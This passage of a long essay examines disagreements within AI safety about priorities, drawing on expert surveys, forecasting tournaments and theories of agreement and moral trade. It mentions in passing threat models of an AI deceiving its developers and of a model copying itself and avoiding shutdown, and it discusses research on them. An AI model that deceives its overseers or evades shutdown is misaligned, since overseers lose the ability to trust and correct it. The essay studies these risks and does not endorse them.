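Multiplying the ratings makes this worse. If two areas are equally tractable, one with an importance of 5 can score at most five times as much as one with an importance of 1. But someone who puts extinction first may think one area is thousands of times as important as another. Badness and probability can take any value in the formula given at the start. An agreement scale reduces them to five steps, which hides the differences that make people with different priorities disagree.

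Tests for weapons-related abilities came second in the ranking. They look essential to someone who fears that a terrorist will use a chatbot to make a nerve agent or a new virus, because a company that knows its model could help can add safeguards or delay its release. Someone who cares only about extinction would keep the tests for biological weapons but lose interest in most of the others, because a nerve agent can't kill everybody. Someone who fears a permanent dictatorship may find the whole area marginal, since a model that refuses to help terrorists might still obey a president. It also looks marginal to many people who put s-risks first, because even a pandemic that killed billions of people wouldn't fill space with suffering minds.

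Tests of how AI systems treat one another came seventh, with a score of 18.35 from seven raters. These tests measure traits such as altruism, spite and resistance to coercion. Few areas are more important if the worst futures come from threats and wars between powerful AIs, as the Center on Long-Term Risk fears, but the tests would hardly matter to someone worried about a lone terrorist.

But people can rate these tests highly without worrying about s-risks. If thousands of AI systems trade shares and react badly to one another, they could easily do $10 billion of damage in an afternoon. Given the high score, the Center on Long-Term Risk may have allies on this research, but they may not share its fears. They might disagree about whether a grant for this area should fund work on spite or on stock-market crashes.

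### From a fear to a research agenda

*Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR AI, shows these links more directly. In 2023 and early 2024, an interviewer asked 17 specialists how AI might cause an existential catastrophe and which research would do most to prevent one. The sample was small and informal and included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and GPT-4 was about the best model available at the time. The interviews are therefore useful mainly as a record of how people reasoned.

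Seven of the specialists accepted some version of the scenario in which misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Evan Hubinger thought the main danger was an AI that deceives its developers. Developers can change how they train a model, but without looking inside it they can't tell whether the change made deception more or less likely. Hubinger therefore considered interpretability essential because it was the only way to rule out deception completely.

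Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1%, and the chance that AI would cause extreme and permanent inequality at about 5%. If a small elite controls the best AI systems and no longer needs anyone else's labour, nothing guarantees that ordinary people will have enough to live on. Belrose therefore supported open-source models, so that everyone would have access to powerful AI. Belrose conceded that these models would make misuse easier, but didn't think terrorism was a big enough risk to change the conclusion.

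Gillian Hadfield feared that AI could cause a collapse of trust in institutions. Banks, courts and schools work because people expect others to follow the rules. If AI systems become part of these institutions and break the rules, people may withdraw, as they do in a bank run. She was therefore running experiments on whether AI systems can learn a society's rules by watching how others behave, including which official signs everyone ignores.

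In these three cases, the research each expert favours follows fairly naturally from what they fear. Funding Hubinger's agenda would do little about Belrose's main worry, and Belrose's favoured policy might alarm someone who fears engineered pandemics.

But people with similar fears also backed different research. Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt wanted the field to put more effort into testing models from the outside, relative to interpretability. Cotra thought such tests could provide up to 85% of what was needed. She thought interpretability might provide all of it, but only after breakthroughs that would probably come too late. Hubinger could agree about the timing and still object that the remaining 15% is what would be needed to detect a deceptive AI.

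Others chose research that didn't depend on any particular disaster scenario. Richard Ngo favoured basic science, arguing that understanding AI helps in ways nobody can predict. This is a sensible response to deep uncertainty, but it offers less help to a funder choosing between two basic science projects.

Some researchers may instead choose an agenda first and then adopt a threat model that makes it look important, which would be another case of suspicious convergence. Holly Elmore, who favoured a pause in AI development, suspected that many people in AI safety wanted the solution to be technical because they enjoyed technical work.

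Changes in AI can make a research agenda better or worse even if nobody's fears change. Nine of the specialists thought the field had relied too much on abstract theory. Hubinger defended the older theoretical work, saying researchers had no capable models to experiment on when they did it. By the time of the interview, he thought the best work was all empirical. Embedded agency is a theoretical topic about how an agent can reason about a world that contains it. In the later survey, eleven people rated it, and it came 59th out of 76.

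### Lists without rankings

Other groups have listed research priorities without ranking them. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to discuss *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). A committee had drafted it from earlier lists, and participants suggested changes over several rounds. The document sorts technical research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after their release. The 2026 version adds a fourth group, on making society more resilient when prevention fails.

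The 2026 version, a self-described "prioritised research agenda", reports a high level of agreement on priorities, but its conclusion states that not all the contributors agree on how to prioritise the research it describes. Both statements can be true, because agreeing that something belongs on a list is much easier than agreeing on what should come first. For example, a specialist in hardware security loses nothing if the list also includes interpretability, but could lose a grant if interpretability is ranked higher.

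The breadth of the 2026 *Singapore Consensus* hides some disagreement, most clearly in its passage on open-weight models, which anybody can download and modify. The passage points out that releasing the weights of some models could enable serious misuse, and that keeping others private could concentrate a great deal of power. Someone who shares Belrose's fear of inequality and someone who fears bioterrorism could both agree with this and still campaign for opposite laws.

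The list is more direct about whether particular methods work. It describes mathematical guarantees as impractical for today's leading models and warns that methods for supervising very capable AI might simply help companies build systems that people can't monitor. These doubts would be useful to a funder, but they don't settle which area should get the money.

The list sorts its priorities by seven areas of policy, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, child safety, mental health and loss of control over AI, but none of the seven is about a person or group using AI to seize power. Research on policy is also outside its scope, although policy and governance was among the summit attendees' top choices for extra resources.

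The *International AI Safety Report* covers the wider evidence, and both versions of the *Singapore Consensus* draw on it. More than 100 independent experts, nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, guided the 2026 edition, according to the digital-policy project CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists as authors both Davidson and Hadshar, who warn of AI-enabled coups, and Dietterich, who complained that the AI Impacts survey took an "AI-doomer" perspective. People with such different outlooks can summarise the evidence together without agreeing on what to fund.

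The first edition of that report described one of the largest disagreements in a passage that the 2025 *Singapore Consensus* quotes. According to the passage, some experts consider it implausible that humans will lose control of AI within the next several years, others consider it likely, and a third group sees a modest risk that deserves attention because the harm would be so great. Members of all three groups could support research on measuring this risk, but they would probably disagree about how much to spend on it and what to give up to fund it.

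For some harms, more research may not be the priority. The 2026 *Singapore Consensus* says that the science of keeping AI from producing sexual images of children is fairly mature, and that the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users can't easily remove. An expert could consider this one of the worst harms AI causes today and still rate further research on it low, because the next $10 million would do more good spent on enforcement.

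## Do the disputes rest on facts or on values?

Sharing evidence and arguments should bring people who disagree about facts closer together, but people who disagree about values could agree on every prediction and still want different things. "Facts" here includes forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, because most arguments about AI catastrophe concern events that haven't happened.

Robert Aumann proved a strong version of the first prediction. He showed that perfectly rational people who start with the same probabilities can't disagree once their conclusions are common knowledge among them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* applies this result to group decisions. But real people start with different probabilities. Suppose two people see evidence that is ten times as likely if AI is deadly as if it is safe. Someone who began at 50% should move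 to about 91%, and someone who began at 0.1% should move to about 1%. Both have reasoned correctly, yet the gap between them has grown from about 50 percentage points to about 90.

A dispute that survives months of argument may therefore still be factual. Rivals in science often fail to settle their disputes too. Some try adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together on the question that divides them. Of the participants surveyed for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said the process had changed somebody's beliefs, 24% said it hadn't and 41% said it was complicated. So if two sides converge after seeing the same evidence, that is a fairly good sign that they disagreed about facts, but we learn much less if they don't converge.

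### Tools or agents

Field emailed about 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 replied. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 43% thought people generally overstate these risks, and 42% thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. At least a fifth of the respondents must have thought both that researchers should be concerned and that people overstate the risks. These views can be consistent, since someone can think the risks deserve some concern and still think that others are far too worried.

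Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future AI systems won't have goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that the catastrophic risks are overstated. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation, and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe. Most of these beliefs are predictions about how machines will behave, which suggests that the dispute is about facts.

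The statement closest to a moral one was that some AI systems, now or in future, may have welfare that we should care about. Agreement with it, at 57%, had little correlation with the other beliefs. So this moral question, at least, didn't divide people in the same way as the question of catastrophe.

"Two worldviews" may be too strong, though. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that minimum one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variance in the other. The same correlations could appear if people were spread evenly between the two poles, with no separate camps.

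Respondents who were more familiar with AI safety tended to be more concerned. Only 21% of respondents had a fair or good knowledge of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

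Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety, and a single survey can't show whether the worry or the reading came first. Knowing about instrumental convergence was also only weakly correlated (0.23) with rejecting the idea that catastrophic risks are overstated.

An experiment within the survey could have helped to answer this. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short readings: a summary of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. Field takes this as a sign that the worldviews are robust. But only 87 people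 reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per reading, and each passage took less than five minutes to read. The experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and even a firm null result would show only that five minutes of reading isn't enough to change people's views.

The comparison with safety researchers is weaker still. They made up 9.3% of the sample, about ten of 111 people, and most came from one fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the survey. Field's averages for them are all multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven answered those questions. They disagreed strongly that catastrophic risks are overstated, but such a small group, mostly from one programme, can't tell us much about the field.

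### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute gave participants far more time in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either experts on particular risks or superforecasters, and they had incentives to share their most persuasive arguments.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion between AI experts and superforecasters did not materially change either group's views. At the end, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 2%. Their estimates of the chance of extinction differed by roughly a factor of eight. Yet the two groups often agreed about AI in the near term.

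By September 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance by then, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four measures of AI progress, experts had assigned an average probability of about 25% to the actual outcomes, and superforecasters about 10%.

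Across all 38 questions, however, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, and their accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. The results therefore gave superforecasters a reason to expect faster progress in AI, but gave neither side much reason to adopt the other's view of extinction.

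### Sceptics and worriers

In April and May 2023, the institute ran a smaller project to find out why the two sides disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. The participants were eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and eleven people who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of the concerned group. Over eight weeks, participants debated online, met opponents in one-to-one video calls and practised summarising each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

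At the start, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.10%, and the concerned group's was 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%.

Even this small change wasn't all due to the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three cited the quickly growing response of governments and the public to AI after the release of GPT-4. Another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover, and so may have been no less worried than before. Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

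The question left little room for the two sides' values to affect their answers. Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Two people with the same beliefs about the world should give the same probability of that, even if one thinks extinction would be a tragedy and the other thinks it would be a relief. The groups' probabilities still differed more than a hundredfold after two months, so they disagreed about facts, or about how to judge them.

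Their definition is much narrower than the usual one because it excludes permanent dictatorships and AI takeovers with many survivors. So we can't learn from the project whether the two groups would have disagreed about how bad those outcomes are.

### How much could one answer settle?

Participants and staff proposed about 250 "cruxes", meaning questions that would have an answer by 2030 and might change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests leading AI models, or a similar project would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

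Rosenberg and colleagues use two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael, to illustrate how much this would help. Blake, a sceptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, from the concerned group, put it at 22.9%.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast now | 0.2% | 22.9% | about 23 points |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.2% | 30.5% | about 30 points |
| If they don't | 0.2% | 19.4% | about 19 points |

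Blake thought there was a 15% chance of such a finding, and Yael thought there was a 31.5% chance. The researchers combined these into a single probability of about 22% and calculated the expected gap:

expected gap = P(yes) × gap if yes + P(no) × gap if no

It comes out a little over one percentage point smaller than the present gap, a reduction of about 5%.

The other 95% of the disagreement isn't necessarily about values. Yael's two possible forecasts, weighted by Yael's own probabilities, average exactly 22.9%, which is Yael's current forecast. This holds for any consistent forecaster, because someone who expected to become less worried on average should be less worried already. The expected gap shrinks only because Blake thinks the alarming result is less likely than Yael does. Rosenberg and colleagues also point out that if one question could be expected to resolve a large disagreement,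 people would probably disagree less already. The actual answer would move Yael's forecast by much more than one point.

An alarming finding would raise the sceptics' median forecast from 0.1% to 1%, though the median sceptic thought there was only a 1% chance of such a finding. Evidence that would sway one group would often not sway the other. The concerned group would be most reassured by progress in alignment research, whereas the sceptics wanted to see whether lethal technologies or real examples of power-seeking AI appeared.

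### A dispute about when

Further questions showed that the two groups agreed on more than their headline forecasts suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives miserable, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

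A different estimate of when the danger will arrive could reverse someone's priorities without any change in their values. If the danger is four centuries away, later generations will understand it better and have time to deal with it, but if it is two decades away, somebody has to start working on it now.

Timing explains only part of the disagreement. Sceptics also expected society to respond better to danger, and thought it would remain hard for an AI to kill every human. The groups were closer on whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, but sceptics still put the chance at 1% and the other group at 32%.

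Several sceptics also said their own forecasts were alarming. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. These two could support many of the concerned group's policies while rejecting its forecasts. But a grant-maker comparing AI with pandemics would still need to know which forecast was right.

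### Forecasts that did converge

In its newer project, the institute repeatedly asks many of the same people for forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of superforecasters, the public, and experts, including computer scientists and economists.

In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, panellists predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The gap between the two groups halved in nine months. Their median dates for AGI, defined more strictly than at the safety leaders' summit, were also similar,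 at 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

AI improved faster than the more sceptical group had predicted, and that group changed its forecasts more than the other group did, as we would expect in a factual dispute. The change was modest, however, and the question was about how important AI would be. People can agree that AI will matter as much as electricity and still disagree about how dangerous it is.

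The next survey, in May and June 2026, linked AI progress more directly to danger. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely it was that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. The median expert also attributed to AI about 30% of the total risk of a catastrophe this size in the slow case and about two thirds in the rapid case.

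So two people with the same values and the same view of how progress affects danger could disagree about whether AI is the biggest threat of its kind because one expects faster progress. The split by AGI timeline at the safety leaders' summit may have a similar explanation. But experts also forecast more political danger if progress is faster. In the rapid case, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Expecting rapid progress can therefore justify more work on AI risks, but it doesn't settle whether misaligned AI or human tyranny should come first.

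### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its co-author Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes. The moderator, physicist Greg Kestin, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed surveys both before and after. Soares was therefore helping to measure how persuasive his own event had been.

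The audience's average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies carried on mostly unimpeded rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it. While 61% of people gave the same answer both times, 29 people raised their estimates and six lowered them. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, whereas two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

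If the dispute is about facts, newcomers should change their estimates most, because they are hearing the arguments for the first time. But the survey had no comparison group, and people who have just heard an author argue that AI will kill everyone may feel some pressure to agree. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this problem, and also that people chose to attend. We also don't know whether the effect lasted. A similar evening with a persuasive sceptic might have lowered newcomers' estimates just as much, in which case the result would mainly show that people new to a subject are easily persuaded.

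The survey also complicates Field's finding about familiarity. Before the event, attendees who knew the subject well were no more worried than those who didn't. The two results may differ because newcomers with no interest in AI risk probably didn't attend.

### What optimists and pessimists argue about

Another way to look for a clash of values is to examine people's arguments. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI. The models broke each argument into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgments. They then looked for contradictions between optimistic and pessimistic arguments, including those of guests who had never met.

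On existential risk, about 40% of the basic contradictions were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts, and only 11% about values. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Values seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, where some guests doubted that a relationship with a machine could be as good as one with a person. However, there were too few of those arguments to rule out chance.

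People often leave their values unstated, so an analysis of transcripts might miss them. Koçak and colleagues had the models infer unstated premises, which supplied more than 40% of the value judgments, but a model can infer a value the speaker doesn't hold. The choice of debate is a bigger limitation, because optimists and pessimists about extinction nearly all agree that it would be terrible and so have little reason to argue about that. The podcast analysis would probably find more disagreement about values if it compared people who want to prevent extinction with people who want to prevent suffering.

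### Mindsets, employers and friends

Rob Bensinger, who ran one of the surveys of safety specialists in 2021, thinks specific predictions aren't the main reason why most machine-learning researchers do so little about existential risk. In a 2022 survey, about half of researchers gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad outcome, yet the field didn't behave as if it believed this. Bensinger blames four habits of mind:

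- People make cautious-sounding predictions when they should be making cautious decisions.
- They wait for an unmistakable alarm before acting.
- They assume that AGI will resemble the AI systems they already know.
- They think about extinction in an abstract way, as if it were a story.

Yudkowsky once illustrated the first habit with the planning of a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes that half the expected number of drivers will use the bridge, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected number, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. A researcher who predicts modest effects from AI may sound cautious like the accountant, but safety requires the engineer's caution.

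One reader replied that many researchers probably don't have a stable probability of extinction. They will write down 10% if asked in a survey, but they doubt that abstract arguments are evidence of anything. On this view, they aren't ignoring a risk they believe in.

The adversarial collaboration supports part of each account. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that humans had driven many less intelligent species to extinction, and gave such arguments more weight. The two groups disagreed about what counts as good evidence, which may be why more evidence did little to resolve their dispute.

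Explaining an opponent's view by their mindset is risky because the opponent can do the same. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* observed that if AI safety researchers are right, they may be among the most important people in history, which gives them a motive to believe it. Another commenter pointed out that anyone predicting something unprecedented has to rely on theory. On other subjects, the concerned group might be just as suspicious of long arguments as the skeptics are.

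Social groups seem to matter too. Participants considered how their forecasts would change if at least three of five well-known alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk. This question was one of the most informative for the concerned group, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered it wouldn't change their forecasts at all, so the answer would probably push the groups further apart. Rosenberg and colleagues think people mostly treat such a change of mind as a sign of new evidence, rather than just copying their friends. That is reasonable, but if each side trusts only its own experts, the same news can't persuade both.

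People's jobs could also influence their views. People paid to build AI have a motive to play down the risks, and those paid to prevent catastrophe have a motive to play them up. In Field's survey, industry respondents were the most likely to consider the risks overstated, and safety researchers were by far the least likely. But people also choose jobs that fit their beliefs. The industry group was small, and it was the group that most firmly rejected the idea that safety work wastes time. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have asked for tools to slow AI development, which would be surprising if salaries alone determined people's views. To separate the effects of jobs from those of beliefs, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after they changed employers.

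### Sorting the disputes

The dispute over how likely AI is to cause extinction looks mostly factual, if "factual" includes disagreements about which evidence to trust. The two sides gave very different answers to a question that values shouldn't affect. Whether to prioritize AI over other large dangers also depends heavily on a forecast of how fast AI will advance. Disputes over research agendas also look factual, because people who fear the same deceptive AI still disagree about whether interpretability will work in time, and experiments can help answer that.

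Moral disagreement is central to the dispute over suffering and survival. No result from METR would change the mind of someone who believes, as DiGiovanni suggests, that no amount of happiness makes up for extreme suffering. But for people with less absolute views, forecasts matter too. The studies of forecasters can't show how much of the dispute comes from values and how much from forecasts, because the participants estimated how likely catastrophes were, not how much happiness would make up for a given amount of suffering.

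The summit survey had no questions about how likely or how bad people thought misaligned AI and human dictatorship were, so its data can't show whether disputes about them rest on facts or values. Disputes about how much proof to demand before acting are also hard to classify. Two people who both put the risk at 5% may disagree about whether AI companies should have to prove their systems safe or critics should have to prove them dangerous. They may have different estimates of how much would be lost by delaying, or one may think it is wrong to impose such a risk on people who never agreed to it.

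Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements now about forecasts and causes could turn into conflicts of identity and values. If that happens, people may stop changing their minds even when the forecasts turn out to be wrong.

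## How can people with different priorities agree on what to do?

If a dispute about priorities rests on values, evidence may never settle it. People still have to decide what to fund and which laws to support, but they can often do so without resolving the dispute.

### Agreeing on a principle or on an action

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked how judges who disagree about basic values manage to decide cases together. He answered that they make incompletely theorized agreements, meaning they agree on something without sharing a complete theory that leads from first principles to a verdict. His later essay, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), focuses on two kinds.

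Sometimes people agree on a principle but not on what it requires. For example, they agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. Legislators may require an agency's rules to be "feasible" or to provide "a margin of safety", and leave officials to decide what that means. Similarly, nearly everyone in AI safety agrees that we should avoid an AI catastrophe, but they disagree about where the money should go.

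People sometimes agree on an action but not on the reasons for it. One person wants to protect endangered species out of a duty to nature, another because ecosystems depend on them, and a third because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. All three can vote for the same law. Sunstein thinks courts depend on agreements like this, since judges have to say who wins and have little time to settle a theory of justice first. Such agreements also let judges show each other respect, because nobody has to attack a colleague's deepest convictions to decide a case.

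People in AI safety agree that catastrophe should be avoided but disagree about priorities, and one way round this is to agree on particular actions. Sunstein quotes Justice Stephen Breyer on the US Sentencing Commission, which relied on past sentences instead of working out a rational scale of punishments. Breyer said the commission couldn't produce such a scale because there were good arguments "pointing in opposite directions", and he invited doubters to rank every crime by the punishment it deserves and compare lists with their friends. People who ranked AI catastrophes would have the same trouble. But the commission could fall back on a long record of judges' decisions, and nobody has a similar record for preventing an AI takeover.

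### From courts to AI policy

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They wanted to reconcile people who work on the harms AI does now, such as biased algorithms, with people who worry about much more powerful future systems.

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, had tried to reconcile the same factions a few years earlier. He called them presentists and futurists, and argued that a more important division is between researchers who build AI because it is intellectually interesting and those who want it to benefit society. Both factions gain when more researchers care about the effects of their work, so each benefits from the other's campaigning. Baum also pointed out that measures against distant catastrophes often have near-term benefits, and people can support them for those benefits alone.

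Stix and Maas recommend an incompletely theorized agreement when people are unlikely to resolve their underlying disagreement soon but share a practical problem that can't wait. One example is caution about publishing AI research that others could misuse. Some people want this caution because they fear crime and disinformation, others because they fear what will happen once anyone can build very advanced systems. Another example is limiting AI tools that let the authorities shape what people see and believe. Such tools threaten citizens' independence today and could help a regime lock in its values permanently.

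The same reasoning applies to some disputes in AI safety. Legal protection for whistleblowers in AI companies should appeal to people who fear misaligned AI, because an employee could report alarming test results, and to people who fear a coup, because an employee could report a secret loyalty.

Stix and Maas also think a united community has more influence on policy than a divided one, and give three historical cases. Biologists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and set common standards for recombinant DNA research. Scientists who opposed missile defences agreed closely on concrete policy goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those defences. Nanotechnology researchers had a bitter public quarrel in 2003 and may have lost a chance to shape policy. But three selected cases can't show how much unity mattered, and the United States and the Soviet Union had their own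 reasons to sign the treaty.

An agreement of this kind can go wrong if it is too vague. A statement like "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" commits nobody to anything, unlike a certification scheme with specified safety tests. Stix and Maas consider a vague agreement the worst outcome, because it produces no policy and still discourages people from arguing about their principles. People may also settle on one policy too early, when a longer argument would have led both sides to prefer another. And since they never worked out how far their agreement extends, it may suddenly collapse when AI changes. Stix and Maas acknowledge that their proposal assumes the problems are urgent, which some people would dispute.

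### When differences cancel out

The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin described a more deceptive kind of agreement, which he called spurious unanimity, where people can all support an action only because their differences in belief and value happen to cancel out.

Suppose Ruth mostly fears a misaligned AI takeover and Tom mostly fears a dictatorship. A bill would merge their country's leading AI companies into one national project. Ruth wants AI to advance more slowly so that researchers have time to make it safe, and she expects the merger to slow it down by ending competition between the companies. Tom wants his country to advance faster so that a foreign dictator doesn't get advanced AI first, and he expects the merger to speed up its progress by pooling chips and staff. The table shows how much each of them values the bill, compared with leaving the companies alone.

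| | Chance that the merger slows AI | Value if it slows AI | Value if it speeds AI up | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 80% | +5 | −10 | +2 |
| Tom | 20% | −10 | +5 | +2 |

Ruth and Tom both support the bill. Suppose a good study convinces them that the chance is 50%. The bill's expected value falls to −2.5 for each, and both now oppose it. If the study had instead confirmed Ruth's estimate, she would still support the bill, but its value to Tom would fall to −7. No shared forecast would lead both to support the bill, because Ruth needs the chance to be above two thirds and Tom needs it to be below one third.

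We usually think that everyone preferring an action is a very good reason to take it. Mongin argued that this reason loses its force when the unanimity is spurious. At least one of the two people must have the wrong forecast, and one of them will regret it if the bill passes.

Agreement can be real even when people have different reasons for it. Ruth supports audits of AI models because they might find goals that arose by accident, and Tom because they might find loyalties that somebody planted. If Ruth came to accept Tom's forecast, she would think the audits less useful, but she would have no reason to oppose them. People can test whether their agreement will last by asking each other whether they would still support the policy if the other side's forecast were correct. A campaign might lose some allies by asking this, but they would probably leave anyway once the evidence came in.

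### Moral trade

People who can't agree on any one action may still agree on a pair of actions. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In Ord's example, Victoria cares most about the suffering of farmed animals, while Paul cares about global poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul becomes a vegetarian. Each makes a small sacrifice to get something they consider much more important, and neither has to persuade the other to change their moral views.

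An invented example shows when such a deal is worth making. Ruth and Tom now each have one unit of money to give away. Each thinks it would do 10 units of good if given to their own favourite project and none if given to the other's. Both think it would do 7 units of good if given to a third project, such as better security at AI companies. The table shows the total good each of them expects from the four possible results.

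| | Tom funds the shared project | Tom funds his favourite |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth funds the shared project** | Ruth 14, Tom 14 | Ruth 7, Tom 17 |
| **Ruth funds her favourite** | Ruth 17, Tom 7 | Ruth 10, Tom 10 |

If they go their separate ways, each gets 10, and if they both fund the shared project, each gets 14. Neither considers security the best use of money, but each gets two units spent on it instead of one unit spent on a favourite. If s is the value of a unit spent on the shared project and F is the value of a unit spent on a favourite, the deal pays when

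2s > F

The deal is worthwhile only if each side values the shared project more than half as much as its favourite. If the project were worth only 4 per unit, the deal would give each side 8, and both should turn it down.

They can relax this condition if they contribute different amounts. Suppose the shared project is worth 7 per unit to Ruth but only 4 to Tom. If Ruth gives it her whole unit and Tom gives half of his, she gets 10.5 and he gets 11, counting the half he keeps for his favourite. A split that benefits both of them exists whenever their values for the shared project add up to more than 10.

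The deal also depends on how much each side values the other's favourite project. If each valued the other's project at 5 per unit, both would get 15 without a deal, more than the 14 they would get with one. Each side often rates the other's favourite highly, as in the bell-curve model, so people with broadly similar values may have less to gain from trade than people who care about quite different things.

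People with opposite aims can gain the most from a deal. Ord imagines two colleagues, Rebecca and Christopher, who are each about to give $1,000 to campaigns over a gun control bill, Rebecca against it and Christopher for it. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so both would do better to give the money to Oxfam, a charity they both like. Even if each is somewhat overconfident and believes their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the opponents', each will still prefer the deal as long as they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own side. In AI policy, a donor who pays lobbyists to keep open-weight models legal could make the same bargain with one who pays lobbyists to restrict them.

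Such bargains are rare, though some have worked. In the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped people in different states swap votes. For example, a supporter of the Green candidate Ralph Nader in a closely fought state could vote for the Democrat Al Gore, and in return a Gore supporter in a safe state would vote for Nader. In 2012 a website called Repledge planned to match donations to the Republicans against donations to the Democrats and send the money to charities instead. It closed before anyone made a trade, and Ord suspects this was because of unresolved questions about election law.

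In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) suggests other reasons why opponents don't cancel their donations. Each side may think its own campaigners are better, and the weaker side may not want to admit its weakness by accepting an unequal rate of exchange. Some people donate mainly to show which side they are on, and they can't do that by giving to a neutral charity.

### Keeping the bargain

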